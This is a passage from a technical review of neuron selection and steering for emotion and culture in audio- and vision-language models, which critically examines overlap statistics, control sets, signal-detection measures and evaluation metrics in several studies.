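Differences of this size can arise by chance. Suppose a neuron has no preference for any emotion, but its firing rate varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of its average is then 0.014 over 50 recordings and 0.032 over ten. With half a million neurons to rank, many will rank high partly by chance. That would explain why sets built from at most ten successes per emotion had weak and inconsistent effects in the speech study, while limits of 20 and 50 gave clearer ones. A selector also always returns a full list,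 even when the labels are meaningless. Zhou produced such lists by shuffling the emotion labels and repeating the whole selection, as a comparison for his real sets.

### Standardised differences and a consensus of rankings

Zhou's own procedure differs from the others in what it measures. He records the product gv instead of the gate value g, and compares each emotion with neutral scenes. His first selector is the standardised mean difference,

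(mean for the emotion − mean for neutral) / pooled standard deviation,

where the pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups. If a neuron averages 0.6 on fearful scenes and 0.4 on neutral ones, with a spread of 0.2, it scores 1. A neuron that averages 5.2 and 5.0 with a spread of 2 scores only 0.1, although the difference between its means is the same. Unlike a firing rate, this score takes account of how strongly a neuron responds, and it separates a rise from a fall.

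Ranking neurons from highest to lowest by a signed score for gv, however, can miss some because of an arbitrary sign. The sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze described leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it turns averages of 0.6 and 0.4 into −0.6 and −0.4, and the score from 1 into −1. The neuron then moves from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Rankings based on the gate value avoid this problem because the gate's sign isn't arbitrary.

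Zhou adds three selectors. The first measures how many standard deviations a neuron's average for the emotion lies from its average over all scenes. The second compares how often the neuron is among the most active 1% in its layer for that emotion and for the other emotions. The third uses the entropy of the neuron's whole distribution of responses, with a sign that shows whether the responses favour the emotion.

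He then combines the four rankings by Borda consensus, a voting method that adds up positions. Each selector supplies a pool of at least 2,048 neurons. Scores within a pool run from 0 for the best neuron to 1 for the worst, and neurons outside the pool also get 1. The consensus score is the average over the four selectors, and lower is better. A neuron that comes first for one selector but is missing from the other three pools scores 0.75, while a neuron 40% of the way down all four pools scores 0.40 and ranks higher. The consensus can therefore consist largely of neurons that no single selector puts at the top.

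Zhou chose the size of the set by training classifiers on the selected neurons alone, with between 32 and 512 neurons per emotion. He settled on 256 for the emotion fear, although accuracy varied only between 65.4% and 67.5% across the sizes tested.

### How far the lists agree

The Jaccard overlap, a standard measure of agreement between two lists, is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It looks low even when agreement is fair, since two lists of 256 neurons that share half their neurons have an overlap of 0.33. The table therefore also gives the share of each list that appears in the other.

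| Lists compared | Jaccard overlap | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two different selectors, same images (Zhou) | 0.000 to 0.030 | 0% to 6% |
| Consensus fear set and sets from resampled images (Zhou) | 0.588 | 74% |
| Consensus fear sets from different folds of the images (Zhou) | 0.203 | 34% |
| Sets from human-judged and machine-judged speech (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.118 | 21% |

Zhou's four rules selected largely different neurons, even though they used the same images and the same recorded values. When each rule selected 256 neurons, any two rules shared at most about 15. He takes this as a sign that the rules capture different senses of "emotion-sensitive". Some of the rules may instead mostly pick up noise, and overlap alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

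The consensus set is more stable, but its reported overlap of 0.588 overstates that stability. Zhou drew 50 random samples from the images, with replacement, and repeated the selection on each. Each sample contains on average about 63% of the original images and no new ones, so the lists being compared come largely from the same data. Even so, fewer than half of the 256 fear neurons (123) appeared in at least 80% of the resampled lists. When he split the images into five folds and compared the resulting lists in pairs, the overlap fell to 0.203.

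In the speech study, Zhao and colleagues built two sets of neurons for each emotion, one from conversions that the emotion classifier had accepted and one from conversions that people had accepted. They kept the rest of the method the same. The two sets for anger overlapped most, with 36% of neurons in common, and those for surprise overlapped least, with 13%.

Still, an average overlap of 21% is far above chance. Two random lists, each containing 0.5% of the neurons, would share about 0.5% of their members, or 2.8% if both lists were confined to the same five of the model's 28 layers. The same neurons appear in both lists because of something about the emotions or the particular recordings. Conversions that passed both judges count towards both lists, so how much of the overlap is due to the recordings depends on how many such conversions there were.

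### Similar layers, different neurons

The two groups of neuron sets in the speech study differ in four-fifths of their members but are spread over the layers in almost the same way. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their layer distributions averaged 0.021, where zero means the distributions are identical. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both kinds of judge lead to neurons in similar layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, these are mainly layers 11 to 15.

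This agreement would be more persuasive if those layers were specific to emotion. In the recognition study, Zhao and colleagues applied the margin rule to the same model and found clusters in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model, Zhao and colleagues found that culture-sensitive neurons also cluster in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8. Emotion in speech and culture in pictures have little in common, so the shared clusters probably reflect something about the network or the selectors. For example, the firing rates of neurons in some layers may vary more with any change of input, so a selector based on large differences would favour those layers whatever the labels were.

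If the neurons selected for recognising happiness lie mostly outside layers 11 to 15 and those selected for expressing it lie mostly inside them, the two sets must consist largely of different neurons. The contrast is weaker in Kimi-Audio, where both emotion studies found a concentration in layers 19 to 22.

### Whether these are "the" emotion neurons

Which neurons are selected for an emotion such as happiness or fear depends on the rule, the examples, the judge and the task, and changing any one of these can replace most of the list. Together, the overlaps are evidence against a model having one definite set of happiness or fear neurons that a good selector will find.

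All of this is compatible with the weaker claim that these lists contain neurons with a real connection to emotion. Suppose 10,000 neurons were about equally informative about fear, and each selector picked 256 of them more or less at random. Two lists would then share six or seven neurons on average, which is within the range Zhou observed. His classifiers are consistent with this, since they predicted fear about as well from 32 neurons as from 512. When information is this redundant, many different lists can work, and small differences in method decide which neurons each list includes.

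A list of neurons needn't be unique to be useful for control. Someone who wants sadder speech can use any set that produces it without damaging the words. Interpreting the results is harder, because a set that works in one task may fail in another. Zhou concluded that "a neuron list is not a circuit" after finding that his fear neurons mattered for recognising fear in photographs but had no clear effect on the model's judgements of earthquake damage.

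A ranking by firing rate also can't show which selection rule is best, because each rule defines success differently. Researchers can compare the rules by intervening on the neurons each one selects. In most of the audio experiments, interventions on the sets chosen by the margin and deviation rules had more emotion-specific effects than interventions on those chosen by firing probability or entropy. The deviation rule did well even though it ignores direction, so neurons like C may be less common among its choices than the example suggests.

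## How specific control is told apart from general disruption

If researchers deactivate a set of sadness neurons and the model then recognises fewer sad clips, they may have removed something specific to sadness or made the model worse at recognising every emotion. To find out which, they measure how deactivating the set affects recognition of other emotions, and compare its effects with those of deactivating other sets of the same size.

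### The self-cross table

Zhao and colleagues arrange their results in a table with a row for each emotion whose neurons they change and a column for each emotion they test. For recognition, each entry is the change in accuracy on clips of the column's emotion. For speech generation, each entry is the change in the share of generated clips that a judge labels with the requested emotion.

The two tables below are invented examples for deactivation, in percentage points. In the first, each set affects mainly its own emotion:

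| Neurons deactivated | Happy clips | Angry clips | Sad clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −12 | +1 | −1 |
| Angry | 0 | −14 | +2 |
| Sad | +1 | −1 | −10 |

In the second, every set damages everything:

| Neurons deactivated | Happy clips | Angry clips | Sad clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −13 | −11 | −12 |
| Angry | −12 | −12 | −13 |
| Sad | −11 | −13 | −11 |

The self-effect is the average of the diagonal entries, which is −12 in both tables. The cross-effect is the average of the other entries, which is +0.3 in the first table and −12 in the second. The self-cross gap is the self-effect minus the cross-effect, which is −12.3 for specific control and zero for general damage. When researchers amplify neurons instead, specific control should produce a positive gap.

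The gap between the self-effect and the average cross-effect can be misleading on its own. If amplification leaves the self-effect at zero and lowers every cross-effect by 12 points, the gap is +12 points, although nothing has become stronger. Averaging can also hide damage, because cross-effects of +15 and −15 cancel out.

To avoid that cancellation, Zhou divides the absolute change for the target emotion by the mean absolute change for the others. This ratio is unstable when the other changes are small. For example, with four emotions, 70 test images for each and fear as the target, the ratio is 27 if the model loses nine correct answers on fearful images and one on the other images. If it loses one more on the other images, the ratio halves to 13.5. Zhou also requires a drop of at least five points for the target emotion and an effect larger than that of any matched control.

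A single row is not enough to show specific control either. If the model's recognition of sadness is fragile, almost any intervention may lower accuracy on sad clips without affecting accuracy on the other emotions. The row for sadness neurons would then look specific, but accuracy on sad clips would fall in every other row too.

### Control sets

The rows for other emotions already act as controls, since the same selector chose their neurons. Researchers add control sets that have no intended connection to any emotion. Zhou uses four kinds:

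- Random neurons, equal in number to the selected ones. If these have no comparable effect, the number of changed neurons can't explain the result.
- Random neurons with the same number in each layer. These test whether changing neurons at those depths is enough, since a disturbance in some layers may do more damage than in others.
- Neurons matched by activation size. For each selected neuron, Zhou draws another from the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10%, or the nearest available. This tests whether the effect comes from removing that much activity, whatever the neurons represent.
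- Neurons selected after shuffling the emotion labels. These test whether the selection procedure finds influential neurons even when the labels are meaningless.

In their recognition study, Zhao and colleagues used only the first kind and averaged over five random sets. They report that a layer-matched version had similar effects in pilot tests, but they did not match activation size.

Shuffling the labels is the most demanding of the four controls, but it can't rule out a confound in the data. If the sad examples also contain particular words, shuffling breaks the labels' link to those words as well as to sadness. A set of neurons that responds to the words would therefore still outperform sets chosen using shuffled labels.

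The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. Zhou computes a p-value, the probability of an effect this large if the selected set were just another control set, as

p = (1 + number of control sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of control sets).

With 20 control sets, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. With five, the minimum is 0.167, however large the effect.

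Dense steering changes a whole hidden state instead of selected neurons, so its usual control is a random direction scaled to the same length. This control rules out the size of the change as an explanation for the effect. It is a fairly easy test, because in a space of 3,584 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model is likely to use. A direction for another attribute is a harder test, and Zhou includes one for happiness alongside the fear direction.

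### A bias towards an answer and better recognition

A model that answers "sad" more often will get more sad clips right, even if it is no better at recognizing emotions. It will also mislabel some happy and angry clips, but those errors are spread over several columns of the self-cross table. The table can therefore show a clear gain on the diagonal and small losses elsewhere, much as it would under specific control.

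The table also omits some errors. If the model used to call an angry clip "happy" and now calls it "sad", its accuracy on angry clips hasn't changed, so no entry changes. Only a full count of the model's answers for each type of clip would show the extra "sad" answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two explanations. It treats each clip as giving the model some amount of evidence for sadness, and the model answers "sad" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of sad clips that the model calls sad, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other clips that it calls sad. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution (0.50 becomes 0, and 0.10 becomes −1.28), the two measures are

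d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for sad clips and for other clips. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the model needs a lot of evidence before it answers "sad". In the invented example below, two different changes raise the hit rate by the same amount:

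| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Readier to answer "sad" | 69% | 22% | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| Better at recognising sadness | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

With equal numbers of sad and other clips, the model that is readier to label clips sad has an overall accuracy of 73.5%, up from 70%, although it is no better at telling sad clips from others. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether discrimination has improved. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models with almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

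Dong and colleagues also separate a high threshold for acting from a preference for an answer word. They asked models whether using a tool was wise, and then whether it was a mistake. A preference for the word "No" makes a model look reluctant to act in the first version and eager in the second, while a high threshold makes it look reluctant in both. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all the reluctance. In their recognition study, Zhao and colleagues randomised the number attached to each emotion in the list of answers. This prevents a preference for a particular number from favouring one emotion, but it doesn't remove a preference for the word "sad".

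Both measures become unreliable when a rate is zero or one, because z is then infinite. In a test on photographs of earthquake damage, the unmodified model in Zhou's study flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. Zhou applied a standard correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which gives d′ = 1.52 and c = 1.35. In such cases, the corrected d′ depends partly on the size of the test. It would be about 2.32 if there had been 280 other buildings and still no false alarms.

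The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of clip. If the evidence instead averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for other clips, and 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 for sad clips, lowering the threshold from 1.28 to 0.5 reduces d′ from 1.43 to 1.17, although the evidence hasn't changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) discusses measures for evidence that varies unequally.

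*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that changes meant to affect only the response bias of language models also moved d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Small changes in d′ are therefore weak evidence. Zhou counts a change of up to 0.10 as no change, a stricter limit than that average.

When controlling expression, a bias is often the goal, since a user who asks for sadder speech wants the output to shift towards sadness whatever the input. Telling bias apart from better recognition matters more in recognition experiments, where a gain on sad clips may be mistaken for an improved ability to recognise sadness.

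### Emotion, words and naturalness in generated speech

In their speech study, Zhao and colleagues measure emotion match rate, word error rate and UTMOS. The emotion match rate is the share of clips that an automatic judge labels with the requested emotion. The word error rate compares the words spoken in a clip with the original text. UTMOS is a neural network's prediction of how natural listeners would find a clip, on a scale from 1 to 5.

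The emotion match rate doesn't measure intensity, because each clip either counts as a match or doesn't. Speech may become noticeably sadder without the judge's label changing from "neutral" to "sad". The rate also depends on how well the judge classifies synthetic speech. One of the two judges, emotion2vec+large, classified 97.6% of 500 clips correctly, but those clips were natural recordings.

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that high accuracy on human speech doesn't carry over to synthetic speech. They trained a version of emotion2vec on human recordings, and it was right 99.64% of the time on a collection of acted speech. On synthetic speech made from the same collection's sentences, it was right 15.31% of the time, even though annotators had removed clips whose emotion was unclear. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, Huang, Wang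 and colleagues (2026) describe a competition for systems that predict listeners' ratings. They used emotion2vec+large, untuned, as a baseline on synthetic emotional speech, and every team that attempted to predict which emotions listeners heard beat it.

A weak judge usually makes a real effect look smaller. If the judge accepts 40% of truly sad clips and 10% of the others, a 20-point rise in the share of truly sad clips appears as a 6-point rise. But this holds only if the intervention doesn't change the judge's error rates. If no clip becomes sadder but a change in the sound makes the judge wrongly accept 16% of the other clips instead of 10%, the apparent gain is also about 6 points.

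The other judge, an audio-language model called Qwen3-Omni-30B, has a different weakness, which is that it seems to identify emotion more from the words than from the voice. Ge and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni and a commercial model, and average accuracy was 73.3% on collections where the words usually reveal the emotion but 19.6% where speakers read the same sentences in different emotions. Instructions to pay attention to the voice didn't help. If amplifying neurons makes a model add "I'm so sorry" to a neutral sentence, a judge of this kind may accept the clip because of the added words, even though they shouldn't be there.

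The word error rate should reflect that addition. Adding those three words to the five-word sentence "The meeting starts at nine" gives a rate of 60%. The number of added words has no limit, so the rate can exceed 100%, and a few runaway outputs can dominate the average. If 95 of 100 clips are perfect and each of the other five contains 200 extra words, the rate for five-word sentences is 200%. The share of clips below some error limit would distinguish this from damage to every clip. The rate also weights all words equally, so changing "nine" to "ten" counts as much as changing "starts" to "begins".

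The rate in the speech study covers only the model's written text, so a mumbled sentence can still score zero. This problem is greatest for interventions on the separate module that turns the language model's output into sound, because the text comes from the language model. Transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser would test the speech itself, but the recogniser would add its own errors.

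UTMOS was trained on listeners' ratings of 187 speech synthesis and voice-conversion systems. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) reports a correlation of more than 0.9 between UTMOS's rankings of whole systems and listeners' rankings, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy on single clips. The paper also cites evidence that predictors of this kind can generalise poorly to newer and better synthesis systems. Huang and Toda altered clean recordings so that a conventional measure of sound quality fell while the UTMOS score stayed high. They searched for such alterations deliberately, so changing neurons may not have the same effect, but a stable score doesn't guarantee stable quality. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends calling such scores "predicted", because no listener gave them. UTMOS also doesn't measure what is said, so a refusal in a pleasant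 voice can score well.

Using human listeners avoids some of these problems, but the listeners in the speech study judged only the emotion and heard no clips made by amplifying random neurons. Including such clips would have tested more directly whether the choice of neurons mattered.

### Rules against degenerate output

At high strengths, an intervention can raise the target measure by breaking the model. For example, a model that answers "fear" to every image gets all the fearful images right, but if there are four equally common emotions, its overall accuracy is 25%, which is chance.

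Zhou therefore accepts a strength only if balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the four emotions, stays at or above both 85% of its original value and 0.519. The target emotion must also make up no more than 80% of all answers. Zhou chose the strengths on one set of images and tested them on a separate set.

These rules exclude collapse but still allow a strong bias. On a balanced test with four emotions, a model that labels 73% of the images fearful could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.52 if it made no other errors. At 80%, the maximum is 0.45, so the accuracy floor already excludes every case the 80% cap would exclude. The cap can exclude further cases only when the test has unequal numbers of each emotion.

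Generated text and speech need other checks because there is no fixed list of answers. For written building reports, Zhou treated a condition as degenerate when most outputs ran to the length limit. In the speech study, Zhao and colleagues checked emotion and words together when they chose examples for selecting neurons, but reported them separately when they evaluated the interventions. Suppose an intervention meant to make speech sad raises the emotion match rate from 50% to 60%, but also raises the share of clips with badly wrong words from 20% to 30%. The additional sad clips may be the same ones whose words became badly wrong, and only a count of clips that pass both tests would show whether this happened.

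## Recognition experiments in audio-language and vision-language models

Recognition tests have a fixed list of answers, so researchers can count how many answers an intervention makes right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran such tests on three audio-language models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. For each clip, the model chose the speaker's emotion from five options, which were randomly renumbered every time. The clips came from IEMOCAP (two-person conversations), MELD (group conversations) and MSP-Podcast (podcast recordings). Each emotion had 200 test clips in IEMOCAP, 200 in MELD and 500 in MSP-Podcast.

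The task was hard for the models even without intervention. Average accuracy over the three collections was 46.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 56.6% for Kimi-Audio and 53.6% for Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Specific losses and general damage

For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues used clips that the model had labelled correctly to select 0.5% of the neurons. They then either deactivated these neurons or scaled their gate values by 1 + α, and tested the model on new clips. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on clips of the emotion they had selected the neurons for and on clips of the other four emotions.

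| Model | Selection rule | Deactivated: same emotion | Deactivated: other emotions | Scaled: same emotion | Scaled: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Margin | −13.50 | +1.75 | +2.73 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Deviation | −13.09 | +0.19 | +2.48 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Firing probability | −7.62 | −7.33 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-Audio | Margin | −11.65 | +0.44 | +1.94 | −0.84 |
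| Kimi-Audio | Deviation | −13.63 | −1.27 | +2.25 | −0.66 |
| Kimi-Audio | Firing probability | +0.27 | −0.55 | −0.99 | −0.78 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Margin | −14.63 | +0.70 | +3.35 | −0.72 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Deviation | −15.17 | −1.96 | +2.97 | −0.36 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Firing probability | −34.62 | −35.30 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

This report gives the cross-effect of scaling Kimi-Audio's margin-selected neurons as −0.84, the value implied by the paper's self-cross gap of 2.78. The paper prints −0.39. A missing minus sign in the MSP-Podcast results would explain the difference.

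In all three models, deactivating neurons chosen by margin or deviation lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 11 to 15 points and changed accuracy on the others by less than 2. The self-cross gap for the margin rule in Qwen2.5-Omni was −15.25 points. Deactivating random sets of the same size changed accuracy by between −0.51 and +0.32 points on average.

In Audio Flamingo 3, deactivating the sets that Zhao and colleagues chose by firing probability clearly caused general damage. Accuracy fell by about 35 points on every emotion, leaving the model at roughly 18%, slightly below chance. A model that had stopped answering properly could score below chance because answers with no recognisable option counted as wrong. Neurons that fire at almost every token probably make a steady contribution that later layers depend on, whatever the emotion. Deactivating sets chosen by the same rule did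 less damage in other models, lowering accuracy by about 7 points on every emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni and hardly affecting Kimi-Audio.

### Accuracy moved from one emotion to another

Deactivating an emotion's neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni slightly better at recognising the other four emotions, and these small gains add up. On MELD, deactivating a margin-selected set lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on the matching emotion and raised it by 3.4 points on each of the others. In a test of 1,000 clips, that means about 39 fewer correct answers on the 200 matching clips and 27 more on the other 800.

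Scaling had the opposite pattern. It raised accuracy on one emotion by an average of 2.73 points but lowered it by 0.60 on each of the other four, so overall accuracy rose by only 0.07 points. Overall accuracy rose by 0.09 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and fell by 0.28 in Kimi-Audio.

These figures are consistent with a bias towards or against particular answers, and Zhao and colleagues describe scaling as biasing predictions towards the target emotion. They don't report full counts of the answers, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the effect is a change in how well the model tells emotions apart.

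### Why removal has a larger effect than amplification

Deactivating Qwen2.5-Omni's margin-selected neurons changed accuracy on the matching emotion about five times as much as scaling them. Part of the difference may come from the size of the intervention. Scaling should change activations by as much as deactivation only when it doubles them (α = 1), and Zhao and colleagues don't state which α they used for their main scaling results.

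Even with α = 1, deactivating the neurons and doubling their activation could affect accuracy by different amounts, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. Suppose the model correctly labels a sad clip, with "sad" scoring 2 above the next option, and the selected neurons add 3 to the score for "sad". Deactivating them puts "sad" 1 behind, so the answer changes. On a sad clip that the model labels neutral, the neurons may be less active. If they add only 0.5 and "sad" trails by 2, doubling them still leaves it 1.5 behind, so the answer stays the same.

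This explanation is plausible because Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons from correctly labelled clips, where the model had presumably detected the emotion. Scaling has less activity to multiply on the clips the model gets wrong. Lack of room for improvement can't be the reason, since Qwen2.5-Omni mislabelled more than half of the clips before scaling.

When Zhao and colleagues deactivated the sets of neurons chosen by firing probability, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell by about 35 points, but scaling the same neurons changed it by less than 0.2 points. A model can therefore depend on neurons without benefiting from more of their activity, so a large effect of deactivation is weak evidence that amplifying those neurons will give control.

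### Amplifying several emotions' neurons at once

To amplify the right set on a given clip, researchers have to know the speaker's emotion already. Zhao and colleagues also tried three methods that don't require this:

- Two passes: the model answers once, and then answers again with the neurons for its first answer amplified.
- Mixture: at each layer, the method measures the average gate value in each emotion's set and amplifies the more active sets more strongly.
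- Union: the method amplifies the sets for all emotions by the same factor.

The union method with doubled gate values raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 54.6% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 46.2% to 46.5% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but lowered it from 56.6% to 53.4% in Kimi-Audio. The mixture method did somewhat better overall, raising accuracy by 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.7 in Audio Flamingo 3 and lowering it by 0.1 in Kimi-Audio. With two passes, Kimi-Audio lost 2.1 points and the others gained at most 0.5. The paper's summary gives α = 0.3 for these averages, but they match its detailed results for α = 1.

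Two passes gave a weak result because amplifying the neurons for the model's first answer mostly reinforces that answer, which was wrong about half the time in these tests.

The union result is more informative. Scaling strengthens each set in proportion to its activity, so doubling all the sets should favour the correct answer if the correct emotion's neurons contribute clearly more than the other sets. The small and inconsistent gains suggest that this is rarely the case on clips the model gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the neurons for different emotions interfere with one another, but they didn't amplify pairs of sets to find out which conflict.

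### Set size, strength and transfer

In Qwen2.5-Omni on MSP-Podcast, deactivating a larger share of the neurons impaired recognition of the matching emotion more, but also that of the other emotions. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5% as a compromise. Steering strength, α, involved a similar trade-off on MELD, where a higher value gave larger gains on the matching emotion but also modestly changed results for the others.

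The number of examples used for selection mattered less. Neuron sets selected from a small pool of correctly labelled clips worked about as well as those selected from hundreds. Consistent with this, MSP-Podcast supplied up to 1,000 clips per emotion for selection, five times as many as the other collections, yet deactivation in Qwen2.5-Omni had its smallest effect there (−7.40 points, compared with −13.50 on IEMOCAP and −19.60 on MELD).

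Zhao and colleagues then deactivated neurons selected from one collection while testing the model on another. In all six combinations, deactivating the neurons selected for an emotion still tended to impair recognition of that emotion the most. The effect varied in strength and was sometimes strong in one direction but weak in the other. Some of these neurons therefore respond to more than the speakers or recording conditions of a single collection. The sets for neutral speech transferred least well, perhaps because the model answers "neutral" when it detects no emotion, so there is no distinctive activity to transfer.

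Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 had clusters of selected neurons in the same layers as Qwen2.5-Omni (layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22). All three models had few selected neurons in layers 15 to 18. Neutral speech was again an exception, as its neurons were distributed over the layers differently from those for the other emotions.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

An intervention can change many answers while barely changing accuracy if it corrects about as many as it spoils. In experiments on culture-sensitive neurons, Zhao and colleagues deactivated the 1% of neurons selected for each culture in three vision-language models. They recorded both the change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures and the share of answers that differed from the unmodified model's.

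| Model | Selection rule | Accuracy, same culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Answers changed, same culture | Answers changed, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Firing probability | +0.96 | +1.07 | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Pangea-7B | Margin | −4.33 | −0.72 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Pangea-7B | Firing probability | +1.00 | +0.89 | 24.1% | 23.8% |
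| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Margin | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Firing probability | −2.50 | −2.74 | 17.8% | 17.7% |

Deactivating the neuron sets chosen by firing probability changed almost a quarter of the answers given by Pangea, a model built for many languages and cultures, without noticeably lowering its accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 answers, seven change from right to wrong, eight from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong option to another. Accuracy rises by one point, although 24 answers have changed. The emotion study reported only accuracy, so its small cross-effects could hide similar changes.

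The margin rule does well on both measures in Qwen2.5-VL. Its sets changed 12.6% of answers about the matching culture but only 4.3% of answers about other cultures, about the same as a random set (4.7%). In LLaVA the difference is much smaller, and a random set changed 7.0% of answers. Neurons selected by entropy caused the largest loss for matching cultures in LLaVA, but the loss for other cultures was nearly identical (−4.43 and −4.44 points, respectively).

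Cultural labels overlap more than emotion labels, and the effects of deactivating their neurons also overlapped more. Zhao and colleagues compared seven Spanish-speaking countries in Qwen2.5-VL. Deactivating the neurons selected for Mexico lowered the score on questions about Mexico by 6.8 points, and deactivating Chile's neurons lowered the score on questions about Chile by 5.1. But deactivating one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another country, close to the 12.0% of answers about Chile that changed when Chile's neurons were deactivated. Some of these neurons may respond to things the countries have in common.

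Results for six language groups within India were inconsistent. Deactivating a group's neurons changed accuracy on that group's questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. The 4.0-point gain, for Marathi, is only four more correct answers on 101 questions, so the small groups have too few questions to support separate conclusions.

Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea partly depend on culture-specific neurons to answer questions about particular cultures. They didn't amplify any culture's neurons, so their results don't show whether doing so would improve the answers or move them towards a chosen culture.

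### Learning a separate multiplier for each neuron

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) selected neurons by their contribution to the correct answer and learned how strongly to scale each one. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four tasks: answering questions about an image, transcribing text in it, writing a caption, and finding the matching caption among 50 candidates. All four tasks used the same 12,000 images, split into 7,000 for selecting neurons, 2,000 for learning the multipliers and 3,000 for testing.

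The selection method starts with the attention heads. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and kept the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement hurt the task most. They then computed each neuron's contribution to the correct answer,

c = z (w · u),

where z is the neuron's activation, w is its column in the output matrix, and u is a direction that raises the model's score for the words of the correct answer. Finally, they disrupted each important head and measured how much c fell. A neuron whose contribution drops from 2.0 to 0.5 scores 1.5, and one whose contribution rises scores zero.

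Unlike a firing rate, c shows whether a neuron contributes for or against the answer. The final score does not always keep this distinction, since a neuron whose c goes from −1 to −3 scores 2 even though it contributes against the answer both times. The formula also leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers.

Deactivating the top 1% of neurons lowered question-answering accuracy from 65.2% to 47.4% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 42.9% in Qwen2.5-VL. Averaged over the four tasks, scores fell by 18% and 22% of their original values, compared with 1% and 2% when random neurons were deactivated. Deactivating neurons chosen by how often they fire lowered scores by an average of about 8% in both models.

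For scaling, Wang and colleagues used a smaller set of neurons from the overlap between tasks that had caused the largest drop. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained one multiplier per neuron so that the model would answer correctly, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The table compares this with doubling the same neurons and with training multipliers for random neurons. All scores are out of 100, but each task has its own measure, so scores aren't comparable between tasks.

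| Model and task | Unmodified | Doubled | Learned multipliers | Learned, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, questions | 65.20 | 66.10 | 67.33 | 65.30 |
| LLaVA, transcription | 57.60 | 58.20 | 60.19 | 57.35 |
| LLaVA, captions | 12.85 | 12.90 | 14.07 | 12.60 |
| LLaVA, retrieval | 93.28 | 93.70 | 96.26 | 93.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions | 67.50 | 67.73 | 69.07 | 67.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, transcription | 65.80 | 66.20 | 67.90 | 65.60 |
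| Qwen2.5-VL, captions | 22.40 | 22.80 | 23.35 | 22.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, retrieval | 94.64 | 94.92 | 95.80 | 94.80 |

Learned multipliers helped more than doubling did in every case. Training can set a multiplier below 1 to weaken neurons that hurt the task, whereas doubling strengthens them along with the rest. Removing the penalty reduced LLaVA's gain on questions from 2.1 points to 0.6.

These gains differ from those in the emotion study because Wang and colleagues scored each task on all its test questions, which had many different correct answers, so a bias towards one answer would hardly help. Deactivating neurons again had a larger effect than scaling them. Deactivating the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval lowered Qwen2.5-VL's question-answering score by about 17.6 points, while scaling some of the same neurons by learned multipliers raised it by 1.6.

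Wang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every comparison in LLaVA, which doesn't fit the spread they give. In samples of 500 test questions, learned multipliers beat doubling by 1.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96, so about one sample in ten would show no advantage. On the full 3,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. The advantage is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than p < 0.001 implies.

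The multipliers transferred only partly to new data. On GQA, another set of questions about images, multipliers learned on the original images raised LLaVA's accuracy from 61.0% to 61.6%. Relearning the multipliers for the same neurons on a fifth of the new data raised it to 62.8%. Multipliers for random neurons made no difference, even after relearning.

### Effects on other tasks

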